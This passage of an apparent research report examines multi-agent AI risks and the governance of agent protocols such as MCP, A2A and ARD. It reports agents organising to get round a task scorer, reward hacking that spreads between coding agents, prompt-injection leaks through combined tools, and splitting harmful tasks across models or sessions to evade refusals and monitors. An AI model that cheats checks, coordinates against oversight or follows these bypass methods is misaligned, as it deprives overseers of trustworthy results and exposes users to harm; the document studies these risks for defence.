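Still, individual agents probably had this aim before the group did. An agent with an impossible task had its own reason to look for a way around the scorer, and many had begun looking before they found the board. Agents had also built an earlier board, which OpenAI unknowingly erased when it rebuilt the software service in early July. New agents built another within about two days of the tests resuming. The old messages were gone, so the habit of building boards must also have come from the models. OpenAI believes the habit began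 in training where agents were allowed to cooperate, then spread to situations where they were not.

The sacrifices are harder to explain this way. An agent that gives up its own chance of success so that others can learn about the scorer is no longer working only on its task. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. But training could also have given every copy of a model a tendency to help other agents, and the group included no unrelated models whose behavior might have ruled this out. About 5% of the agents ran a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it came from the same company.

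### Why two groups cooperated and one did not

The three groups differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Moltbook | Navier–Stokes | July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Over 2 million on the site | About 10,000 at once | About 1,200 on the board |
| Shared task | None | One problem | Separate tasks, one common obstacle |
| Channel | Public posts and comments | Messages within groups, with ideas passed between groups | Improvised message board |
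| Base model | Several | One, updated during the run | About 95% one model |
| Central direction | None | OpenAI's researchers | No human direction, but some agents coordinated others |

Moltbook shows that a channel and a large population of fairly capable agents are not enough to produce cooperation. The July agents cooperated without human direction, so such direction is not necessary, although coordinators soon appeared among them. Both groups that cooperated had a goal that most members shared and could not easily achieve alone. This is probably the most important difference from Moltbook, where an agent gained nothing by answering a stranger's question.

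A common base model may also have helped. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from different companies might have needed longer explanations or trusted each other less. But the agents that cooperated also ran newer and stronger models than those on Moltbook, and some of the July agents had budgets that let them run for days. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of this many differences.

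The cases also provide little evidence about shared protocols. Neither METR nor OpenAI attributes the cooperation to MCP or A2A. In September the agents used a system that OpenAI had built for them, and in July they wrote short messages in a place not meant for communication. Within days, the July agents had made rough versions of several A2A features, including names, task assignments and a way to reply. They could do this because they already shared a language and could work out each other's meaning. A standard protocol might have saved them some trouble or helped agents from other companies join, but measuring its effect would require comparing similar groups with and without one.

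These agents were also general. OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the July agents could write software, do research and negotiate with each other before they found the board. Their success shows what a group of general agents can do together. The patchwork hypothesis starts from narrow parts. Stein's census covers those parts, but it records that people installed them, not what any agent did with them.

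## Harms from combining components that are each acceptable alone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were highly capable and had organised themselves, but connected components can do damage without either advantage. A few ordinary tools and one obedient model may be enough. Four mechanisms can produce such harm, and each needs a different remedy:

- **Joined permissions:** several things that are safe to allow separately add up to something nobody would have allowed.
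- **Spreading behaviour:** one agent picks up a bad practice from another.
- **Correlated errors:** agents built on the same model make the same mistake, even if they never communicate.
- **Divided responsibility:** each maker looks after its own component, and nobody looks after the combination.

### Three tools and one leak

Suppose a woman connects her AI assistant to three tools. One reads her private files, one reads web pages and one sends messages. Each works as described, and she has good reason to approve each on its own. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains how the combination can expose her files to a stranger. A language model receives everything as one run of text and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those written into a web page by someone else. If she asks the assistant to summarize a page containing instructions to collect private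 documents and send them away, it may follow those instructions.

Removing any one of the tools prevents the leak. Without the file tool, the model has nothing private to send; without the web tool, the stranger cannot reach the model; and without the message tool, the model cannot send the files out. Every pair of tools is therefore acceptable too, so a reviewer who checked them two at a time would miss the leak. In practice, one tool often has several of these abilities. An email tool, for example, reads private messages and also takes in text from strangers.

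MCP keeps servers from seeing each other's data, but that doesn't prevent the leak, because the model reads what all of them return. The stranger supplies the goal, so the leak doesn't require a collective one. It doesn't require general intelligence either, since a fairly limited model would be enough if it can call tools and follows instructions.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 of them (27.2%) had at least one tool that could form part of such a chain. If someone picked ten of these servers at random, the chance of including at least one of the 370 would be 1 − 0.728¹⁰ = 96%. This does not estimate how many users are exposed, because a complete leak needs all three abilities and people do not pick servers at random.

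A company that controls the whole product can fix the problem. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness, and their makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. Users who combine tools themselves have no company to do this for them, and Willison complains that MCP encourages them to mix tools from different sources.

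The optional setting described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also restricts how data can leave ChatGPT, partly by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because it enforces its limits with fixed rules rather than a second model, which a hostile page might fool. OpenAI concedes that some risk may remain, including from "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". In workplaces, the setting does not switch off every connected app, so an administrator still has to decide which ones are safe to leave on.

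### Why approving the parts is not enough

Security researchers knew long before language models that connecting two secure systems can create an insecure one. Several papers from 2026 prove versions of this for AI.

The simplest is by Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. One agent has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden ability becomes available to anyone with both. Neither agent can reach it alone, but together they can. Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools, and found that 42.6% had a step requiring more than one ability at once. This shows that the structure is common in ordinary work, but not that the results are often dangerous. (A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so its author may have a commercial interest in them.)

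*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows why a list of approved agents cannot solve the problem. Suppose there are two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 transmits the number 1 and stops, and sender 2 transmits the number 2 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. All four are harmless alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list that permits every safe pair must include all four agents. But the list then permits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. A stricter list could prevent this only by also banning some harmless pairs.

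Two agents can provably split a dangerous program into halves that are each harmless. If each agent has its own monitor, both monitors will let their half through, even if they could perfectly recognise the whole program. A monitor that saw both agents could put the halves together, but under A2A the agents may belong to different companies that keep their agents' workings private from each other.

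These proofs use agents designed to fail, so they show that approved parts are not guaranteed to be safe together, but not how often such combinations fail. *Runaway Reaction* (2026), which studies the packaged skills that people add to agents, states that if a combination is safe, each skill in it is safe, but not the reverse. The first claim holds in the paper's model because combining skills can only add possible actions, but real components can also remove them. For example, a payment tool that is unsafe alone may be safe when another component requires confirmation.

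### Combining models

Two models can similarly be combined to do harm if one has the necessary skill and the other complies with harmful requests. In 2024, the strongest models usually refused such requests, while weaker ones often agreed but did the work badly. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weak one.

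Jones and colleagues tested two models on 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time. When the task was split between them, they succeeded 43% of the time, although nobody broke Claude's safeguards and Claude produced nothing harmful. When Llama handled both parts of the split task, it succeeded only about 3% of the time, so the gain came from combining different models and not merely from dividing the work.

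Llama and Opus had the largest gain of any pair. Mistral 7B, another weak model, was not very safe even alone, producing flawed code 24% of the time by itself and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models tended to refuse and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. A weak model that sent GPT-5 a series of innocent-looking questions and combined the replies was right 50.6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because the 1.3% mostly reflects refusals and random guessing would score higher. Franco and Gershenson describe another experiment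 in which models refused 88% to 96% of complete harmful tasks, but only 6% to 17% when the experimenters split the tasks across separate sessions.

A provider can defend itself by looking at a user's requests over time instead of judging each one alone. Brown and colleagues found this defense promising, but it works only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same person, who might open several accounts. The defense is harder still if the person divides the requests among several providers, since none of them receives the whole series.

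### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating passes between coding agents. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80% of them ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submitted programs. An automatic check had labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

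Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These two groups formed on their own as the teams worked, so they might have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on.

In later experiments, Vaid therefore wrote the record in advance and changed one feature at a time. The agents had the same model, instructions and problems, so any difference had to come from the record. The table shows how many agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and when it contained one.

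| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a different study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

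The 44% cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna is far above the 7% for agents working alone. The difference comes mostly from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams without it, only 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty. The sentence probably also explains why a third of the agents in the first team experiment cheated before there was anything to copy.

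Agents may not need a teammate to copy a cheat. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, 84 of 84 agents copied it, and 72 of 84 copied it when told it was their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from seeing a cheat that worked, with teammates mattering mainly because they supply one.

Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When the record showed that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents apparently learn from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and they still know how after it is rejected.

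Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. About a third of the submissions came from networks working on a different problem, where no other agent cheated. The comparison between agents with and without cheating neighbours is also weaker evidence than the experiments with a prepared record, because Vaid controlled only where the cheating began.

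The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, which suggests that starting a new conversation removes most of the effect.

The agents did not need a collective goal for this, since each was only trying to get its own program accepted. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how often cheating would spread in other kinds of work. But agents at many companies share code and notes, and Vaid's results suggest that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will break a rule once it sees what others got away with.

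### The same mistake in many places

Suppose three agents vote on whether an email is fraudulent, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If the agents are copies that misjudge the same emails, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra agents don't reduce errors. The same could happen across companies that have no contact with each other. If thousands of them use one model, their agents could all misread an ambiguous tool description on the same day, much as the Morris worm got into thousands of machines that ran the same software.

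An error rate that is acceptable to one company may be unacceptable to society if many companies' errors happen at the same time. An hour-long failure of one bank's payment agent is a minor disruption, but if every bank's agent fails in the same hour, people cannot buy food.

There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the spread of cheating. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models have correlated failures, which become more serious when people deploy the models together. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran the same model as the workers, so agents that share a model do not always share a blind spot. Using the same model throughout can even help, since a network made up entirely of Claude Opus 5.5 agents would probably not have spread the cheat.

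An experimenter could distinguish correlated errors from spreading behaviour by cutting the connections between agents. Copied behaviour should then become rarer, while mistakes that come from the model they share should continue until the experimenter switches some of the agents to a different model.

### Nobody's job

In the three-tool leak, the maker of each tool can truthfully say that it worked as described. The maker of the assistant did not choose the tools, and the user may not know that combining them is dangerous. Whatever their legal duties, none of them has the specific task of examining the combination. Similarly, in the Flash Crash, each trading program did roughly what its owner had built it to do.

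The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes many such gaps in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. MCP left much of the security to developers, many of whom omitted authentication entirely. A server the user has approved can often change what it does or which data it accesses without new approval. The NSA also gives a hypothetical example in which a programmer puts a weather server online without restrictions because weather data is not sensitive. Another programmer later reuses it to handle information about people at each location. The decision to leave the server unrestricted was reasonable for weather data, but the second programmer may not know about it.

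Divided responsibility makes the other three mechanisms harder to notice and slower to fix, because the evidence is spread across several organisations and each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. It rarely causes damage by itself.

### What a standard makes easier

Without MCP, people would still connect AI to their files and messages, often with a quick script that contains a password. Defenders of standard interfaces argue that these improvised connections are worse, because a company's security staff can't easily find them, limit them or switch them off.

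Malik and colleagues give the example of a company with 50 developers. If every developer's agent has a command line, the company has to isolate each agent in its own container and reconstruct events from command histories. With MCP, it can run one server that uses the company's normal login, gives each developer different permissions and records every call in the same format. They conclude that the command line's risks are built in, while MCP's are manageable. But much of this conclusion follows from their assumption that the command line is unrestricted and the MCP server is properly configured.

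Many real servers are not so well configured. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations kept no log or recorded very little. *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports that 30.5% of the 332,130 remote servers contacted without a password in November 2026 replied with a list of their tools. These servers are not necessarily insecure, since a public weather service, for example, has no reason to demand a password, but the result shows how much depends on each owner's judgement.

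Central control has improved since the NSA wrote its guidance. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, recalls that developers often connected a dozen servers before the staff who run a company's systems could ask about them. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made each request self-contained, which lets those staff manage MCP like the rest of their infrastructure. An extension that the MCP project finished in June lets a company control access to servers through its employee login system. In the version described in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an administrator approves a connection once and employees receive it according to their role. Revoking access should also be easier, since an administrator can change a role instead of searching 50 scripts for passwords.

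But these controls mostly determine whether a person may use a particular server, and each of the three tools in the leak would pass that test individually. An employee whose role includes files, web pages and messages may now get all three automatically when she first logs in. A better rule would forbid any session from combining the three abilities. A standard makes such a rule easier to write because all the tools are described in the same format. But MCP's labels for what a tool does are optional and come from the tool's maker, so the rule would depend on labels that might be missing or false.

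Asking people to approve each action is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one request to run a plainly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers refused. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large.

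The automatic check also examines where data is going and whether the action fits the user's request, so it comes closer to evaluating a combination of tools than any single-tool permission does. In a separate test by an outside company, none of 720 attempts to mislead Anthropic's newest models with planted instructions succeeded while the check was on. The test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, and no failures across 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Willison agreed that the check is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation. The check is part of the coding agent and covers ordinary shell commands, so little of this protection comes from MCP.

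For a company that would have connected the same tools anyway, a well-run standard interface is probably safer than a collection of scripts. But MCP makes tools easier to connect, so people are likely to connect more of them, including in combinations that no one has examined. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare incidents at similar companies with and without the standard, and count the extra connections as part of its effect.

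## Who controls the protocols and what the law covers

A rule that stopped any session from combining private files, web pages and outgoing messages would prevent the three-tool leak, and several groups could help put it in place. MCP's maintainers could write it into the specification. The owners of registries, which are searchable lists of tools, could refuse to list a tool that doesn't declare what it does. Application makers could build the rule into their products, and a company's administrators could switch it on for their staff. Most of these groups can act without the others.

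### How a change gets into MCP

The labels that describe what a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool does are optional, so the first step might be to make them compulsory. That would need a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that sets out a design and the reasons for it. MCP's *SEP Guidelines* require one from anyone who wants to add a feature, break compatibility with existing software or change anything controversial. Bug fixes and clarifications need only an ordinary code submission.

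The author first tries to persuade members of the relevant working group to sponsor the idea. Without a sponsor, the proposal stays a public draft until the project closes it after 180 days, although a later sponsor can revive it. The author also has to build a working prototype. The proposal must address security, even if it has no effect on it.

A small group called the core maintainers meets every two weeks to accept proposals, reject them or send them back with comments. It looks for a clear benefit, support from the community and a good fit with the project's plans. After a proposal is accepted, its author must write the specification text and finish a reference implementation before it becomes final. If the change affects how software behaves, somebody must also write a test that accounts for every "must" and "should" in the proposal.

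Such a test could confirm that software sends and reads the new label, but not that a tool's maker filled it in truthfully. A feature can also reach Final status before people can use it, since the guidelines don't require MCP's official development kits to support it first.

Some protocol changes take much longer than others. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) list of proposals, the one to make MCP stateless dates from June 2025, 13 months before the version that included it. The proposal to discourage sampling dates from April 2026, three months before that same version.

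Until recently, an individual maintainer could sponsor a proposal. The current rules, which follow a proposal from September 2026, give that job to working groups. The core maintainers can also sponsor proposals, but the guidelines describe this as an exception. Lane (2026) reports in *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* that MCP's Agents Working Group became an interest group on 16 October. Interest groups discuss problems but cannot sponsor proposals, so people who want new rules for agents must now start a working group if no other one covers the subject.

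### Who the maintainers are

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three ranks of maintainer. Ordinary maintainers look after one part of the project, such as a development kit. Core maintainers steer the specification and can overrule ordinary maintainers by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. At the start of December 2026, the project listed two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other core maintainers.

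Both leads work for Anthropic, so its employees hold the vetoes. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced that Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS) would become a core maintainer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) identifies two more core maintainers, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Through these core maintainers, Anthropic's rivals also have votes.

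Only a lead can propose an amendment to the governance rules, so the core maintainers cannot abolish the veto on their own. An amendment then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the legal entity that holds MCP. Under MCP's contributor ladder, leads serve for life, and when one leaves, the remaining lead picks the successor.

Other rules should make it harder for any one company to take over. The Model Context Protocol's governance document assigns seats to people rather than employers, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat. The contributor ladder normally requires a new member to have two sponsors from different organisations, and a future maintainer to have shown they can put MCP's interests above their employer's. But a core or lead maintainer can sponsor a new member alone, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether a maintainer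 puts MCP's interests first. The written rules would not stop Anthropic's employees from misusing the veto, though none of this shows that they have.

### What moved to the foundation

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. Block contributed the agent goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, according to the launch statement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

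The move affected ownership and money much more than technical decisions. The foundation's board sets budgets, recruits members and approves new projects, but each project keeps control of its own design. Model Context Protocol (2025) wrote in its announcement, "For MCP little changes", and the same maintainers stayed in charge. LF Projects now sets the rules for using MCP's trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and license new code and specification text under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy and alter them.

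Companies can pay for a say in the Agentic AI Foundation. Each of its eight founding Platinum members contributed $350,000 and has a representative on the technical committee, which the foundation described in February 2026. By October the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The two structures also share some people, such as Cooper, who is both an MCP core maintainer and a member of the foundation's Governing Board.

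The open licence lets dissatisfied companies copy the specification and publish their own version. Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS could do this if the leads vetoed a change that everybody else wanted. But if only one company's applications supported the new version, they would lose access to most of the existing tools. The threat to leave is therefore credible only if several large companies would leave together.

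### Registries, applications and default permissions

A registry's owner can set stricter requirements than the protocol does. Google offers businesses an Agent Registry that gives each tool or agent a unique name, enforces rules on what agents may contact outside the company, and pins tools, or holds them to a fixed version. Pinning addresses one of the gaps the NSA described, that a server can change what it does after a user has approved it. Google did not need MCP's maintainers to agree to any of this, and it could also refuse to list unlabelled tools without their agreement.

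Popular applications may have more influence still, because a tool is useless to people whose application won't call it. Huawei has made A2A the protocol between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect to such assistants, which lets people ask the assistant to make a call or send a message, with authorisation required on both sides. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a success for A2A. The example shows that the protocol has reached large Chinese platforms, and also that a company can decide how thousands of developers use a protocol it did not write.

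Application makers and employers mostly decide the default permissions, which apply to most users because few people change their settings. MCP recommends an approval step but does not require one, and most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined don't have one. In Claude Code, Anthropic replaced constant approval requests with an automatic check as the default, without having to change MCP.

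The rule against combining the three abilities would protect most users within weeks if the makers of the three or four most popular applications adopted it, and hardly anyone if they didn't, whether or not it was in the specification.

### A2A under the same roof

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as fellow founders. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. When A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, the foundation argued that a partnership that includes direct competitors can last only if no participant controls the protocol.

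This is a good reason for competitors to want neutral governance, but it doesn't show who approves changes. MCP belongs to the same foundation, yet two employees of one company can veto any change to it. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that housing A2A and MCP in the same foundation could also make AI systems more modular, so that businesses can switch between models according to cost or performance.

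The two protocols remain separate, though, and a safety rule in one does not carry over to the other. If MCP did ban sessions that combine the three abilities, an agent could still read private files itself and ask another company's agent, through A2A, to read web pages and send messages. A2A lets the second company keep its agent's tools private, so the first agent's host might not be able to tell that the two agents had all three abilities between them.

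### Who decides which tools an agent finds

Until recently, a person usually chose an agent's connections. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed standard that would let the agent's application look for connections while it works. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* compares it to a search engine. A tool's owner publishes a short description in a file on its own website, and discovery services collect and index these files. For example, when an agent needs to convert a batch of invoices, its application describes the task in ordinary language and receives a ranked list of tools, with instructions for reaching them. The application then calls the one it selects through MCP, A2A or another protocol.

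This makes the untested combinations described earlier much more likely. A tool published last week could end up in the same task as a company's private records without anyone at the company having heard of the tool. ARD leaves login, permission and trust to other systems, so the application would have to prevent this.

Its ranking could also mislead a model. Publishers write a few sample requests that their tool can handle, and the service scores each tool from 0 to 100 on how well it matches the task. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* explains that the standard forbids treating this score as a measure of safety. But an application that always calls the top result will in effect do so anyway, and publishers will have a reason to write sample requests that raise their tools' ranking, much as website owners tailor their pages to search engines.

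ARD is designed for many discovery services, which can refer applications to each other, rather than a single worldwide catalogue. It uses internet domain names to establish who published a tool, so no central body has to assign names. A company could run a service that returns only its own tools and those of vendors it trusts. Microsoft writes, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." An administrator could use that control to keep dangerous combinations of tools away from staff, but a large platform could also use it to favour its own products.

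GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already has an agent finder that lets its coding assistant, Copilot, search either a catalogue of public tools that GitHub curates or a company's private registry. A toolmaker that GitHub leaves out can still publish a valid description of its tool, but developers who rely on GitHub's catalogue won't come across it.

Fewer people control the text of ARD than that of MCP. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) describes version 0.91, dated 26 August, as a proposal. Junjie Bu works at Google and Shaun Smith at Hugging Face, and R.V. Guha was at Microsoft when the first draft came out in May. According to API Evangelist, a site that tracks software interfaces, the three authors approved all changes to that draft. They kept a public record of nine design decisions, but the project had no charter, foundation or working groups.

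So far this control matters little, because hardly anyone uses the standard. API Evangelist checked 43,834 domains and found nine that published an ARD catalogue. None of the nine catalogues fully followed the specification. Only two of the 11 organisations listed as contributors had published a catalogue on their own domains.

ARD also has competition. According to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026), the Linux Foundation took in the Agent Name Service on 10 November 2026. The service uses the internet's domain name system to find agents and verify their identity. The foundation already hosted AGNTCY, an agent discovery and identity project that began at Cisco. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, counts several more protocols for agents, including a proposal to stop using the web's own transport protocol for their traffic. She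 points out that whoever controls how services are found can influence which ones are easy to find, or can be found at all. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her that organisations were in a "land grab".

### Whether a company can capture an open standard

A company could capture an open standard by controlling how people use it, even without controlling its text. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, cites Android as a warning. Android's basic code is open, so any manufacturer can put it on a phone. But a manufacturer that wanted any of Google's apps, such as Maps or YouTube, had to install all of them and make some of Google's services the default. Many apps from other companies also relied on Google Play Services, which is not part of the open code, so an Android phone without it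 could run little of what customers expected.

The essay describes two ways this could happen to MCP. First, a company could put its improvements into its product instead of the protocol. Anthropic added a tool search feature to its own software a few days before it donated MCP. OpenAI's kit for building apps inside ChatGPT worked with any MCP server, but it also required chat application features that OpenAI had documented poorly and not intended for other companies' applications.

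The second way is through hosting. Developers used to run the agent's loop on their own machines and call a company's model over the internet, which made it fairly easy to switch models. Since March 2025, OpenAI has offered to run the whole loop on its servers, and Google later launched something similar. OpenAI's own search tool then runs close to the agent, while a call to somebody else's MCP server has to leave OpenAI's servers and return. If each trip adds 0.3 seconds, a job with 100 calls takes half a minute longer. Developers may choose OpenAI's tools for that reason alone, and leaving OpenAI later would mean replacing the tools and the agent software as well as the model. The essay's remedy is to let developers run their own MCP servers in the same cloud as the agent.

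Defenders of the foundation don't deny that one company's product may come to dominate. Jim Zemlin, who leads the Linux Foundation, told TechCrunch that this would not necessarily be bad. The essay quotes him citing Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines, as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control".

Zemlin may be right about how products come to dominate, but the critics worry mainly about what happens afterwards. Many people chose Android because it was good, but Google could still use its position to promote its other services. A better test is whether companies contribute their improvements to the common standard and whether their customers can leave.

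The record on sharing was encouraging at the end of 2025. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and an independent project had jointly proposed an official extension to cover much of what OpenAI had added for ChatGPT, and the essay acknowledges a good track record. It is more worrying that hosted agents were making it harder to switch. A company with a popular hosted agent could steer MCP without any votes, though Anthropic's veto gets the attention because it is in writing.

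Competition law can deal with some of this. In 2018 the EU found that much of Google's conduct with Android was illegal and fined it €4.34 billion. European users now get a choice of browsers and search apps, and manufacturers can install rival apps without losing the Play Store. Google's final appeal was still pending in December 2025, seven years after the decision. But competition law is about market power, so it doesn't cover a connection that hurts somebody without shutting out a competitor.

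### One accident and three state laws

Suppose a pharmacy uses an ordering application made by a small software company. The application runs on a large AI company's model and checks the pharmacy's stock through an MCP server that a volunteer wrote. The server reports 200 tablets of a heart drug as "200". The model interprets this as 200 boxes, so the application orders none, and patients go without their medicine. The server's number was correct, the model's interpretation was reasonable, and the application followed the model's output.

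Three American states have passed laws aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced models. They differ in when they start and what they require:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
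| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's audits as the first that any state has required of large developers. If an accident happened in early December 2026, only California's law, of these three states' laws, would be in force.

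Of the three parties, these laws would cover the company that made the model, if it is large enough. They would not cover the volunteer, who has not developed a model. Nor would they cover the software company, which has only built on somebody else's model, unless it also developed advanced models of its own.

Even the model's developer might not have to report a stock error at one pharmacy, which may well not count as a critical safety incident. The developer might never hear of the error, because the software company and the volunteer hold the records that would show what went wrong. None of the duties in the table applies to the connection itself, so none requires anyone to test the model, the server and the application together before a pharmacy relies on them. An audit of the developer could examine how it tests its model with tools in general, but could hardly cover each of the thousands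 of published servers.

The pharmacy could still sue under ordinary contract or negligence law. It has a contract with the software company but probably none with the volunteer, who may also have published the server under a licence like Apache 2.0, which disclaims warranties as far as the law allows. The software company seems the obvious defendant, since it chose the model and let the application place orders without asking a pharmacist. Its position would be much stronger if the pharmacy had added the volunteer's server itself, which MCP makes easy, because the company could then say it had never seen the server. The volunteer could also claim never to have seen the application.

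## Precedents and proposals for governing the connections

Nobody in the pharmacy case saw the whole system. Telephone companies, stock exchanges and browser makers have also had to deal with devices and programs made by others that they could not fully inspect. In each case somebody put a check at one point in the chain, and its position largely determined which harms it could catch.

### The telephone socket

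Until 1968, American telephone companies banned almost any equipment they had not supplied, whether customers attached it "physically, by induction or otherwise". The ban covered the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed sound between the caller and a two-way radio. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

AT&T argued that it was responsible for the telephone system and so needed absolute control over every part. It warned that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, rejected both arguments. Its ruling, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices along with harmful ones. Telephone companies could still block harmful devices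 and set reasonable standards for the rest.

AT&T then required customers to use an interface supplied by the telephone company for any device they wired to the network. The FCC let this requirement take effect without formally approving it. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented from the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), complaining that reformers' public victories could be "very quickly lost in the dark backrooms of practical implementation". In 1973, state regulators who had studied 1,523 equipment problems concluded that customers' own devices had made service worse. According to the online History of Computer Communications, the FCC replied five weeks later that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between those devices and the telephone companies' own.

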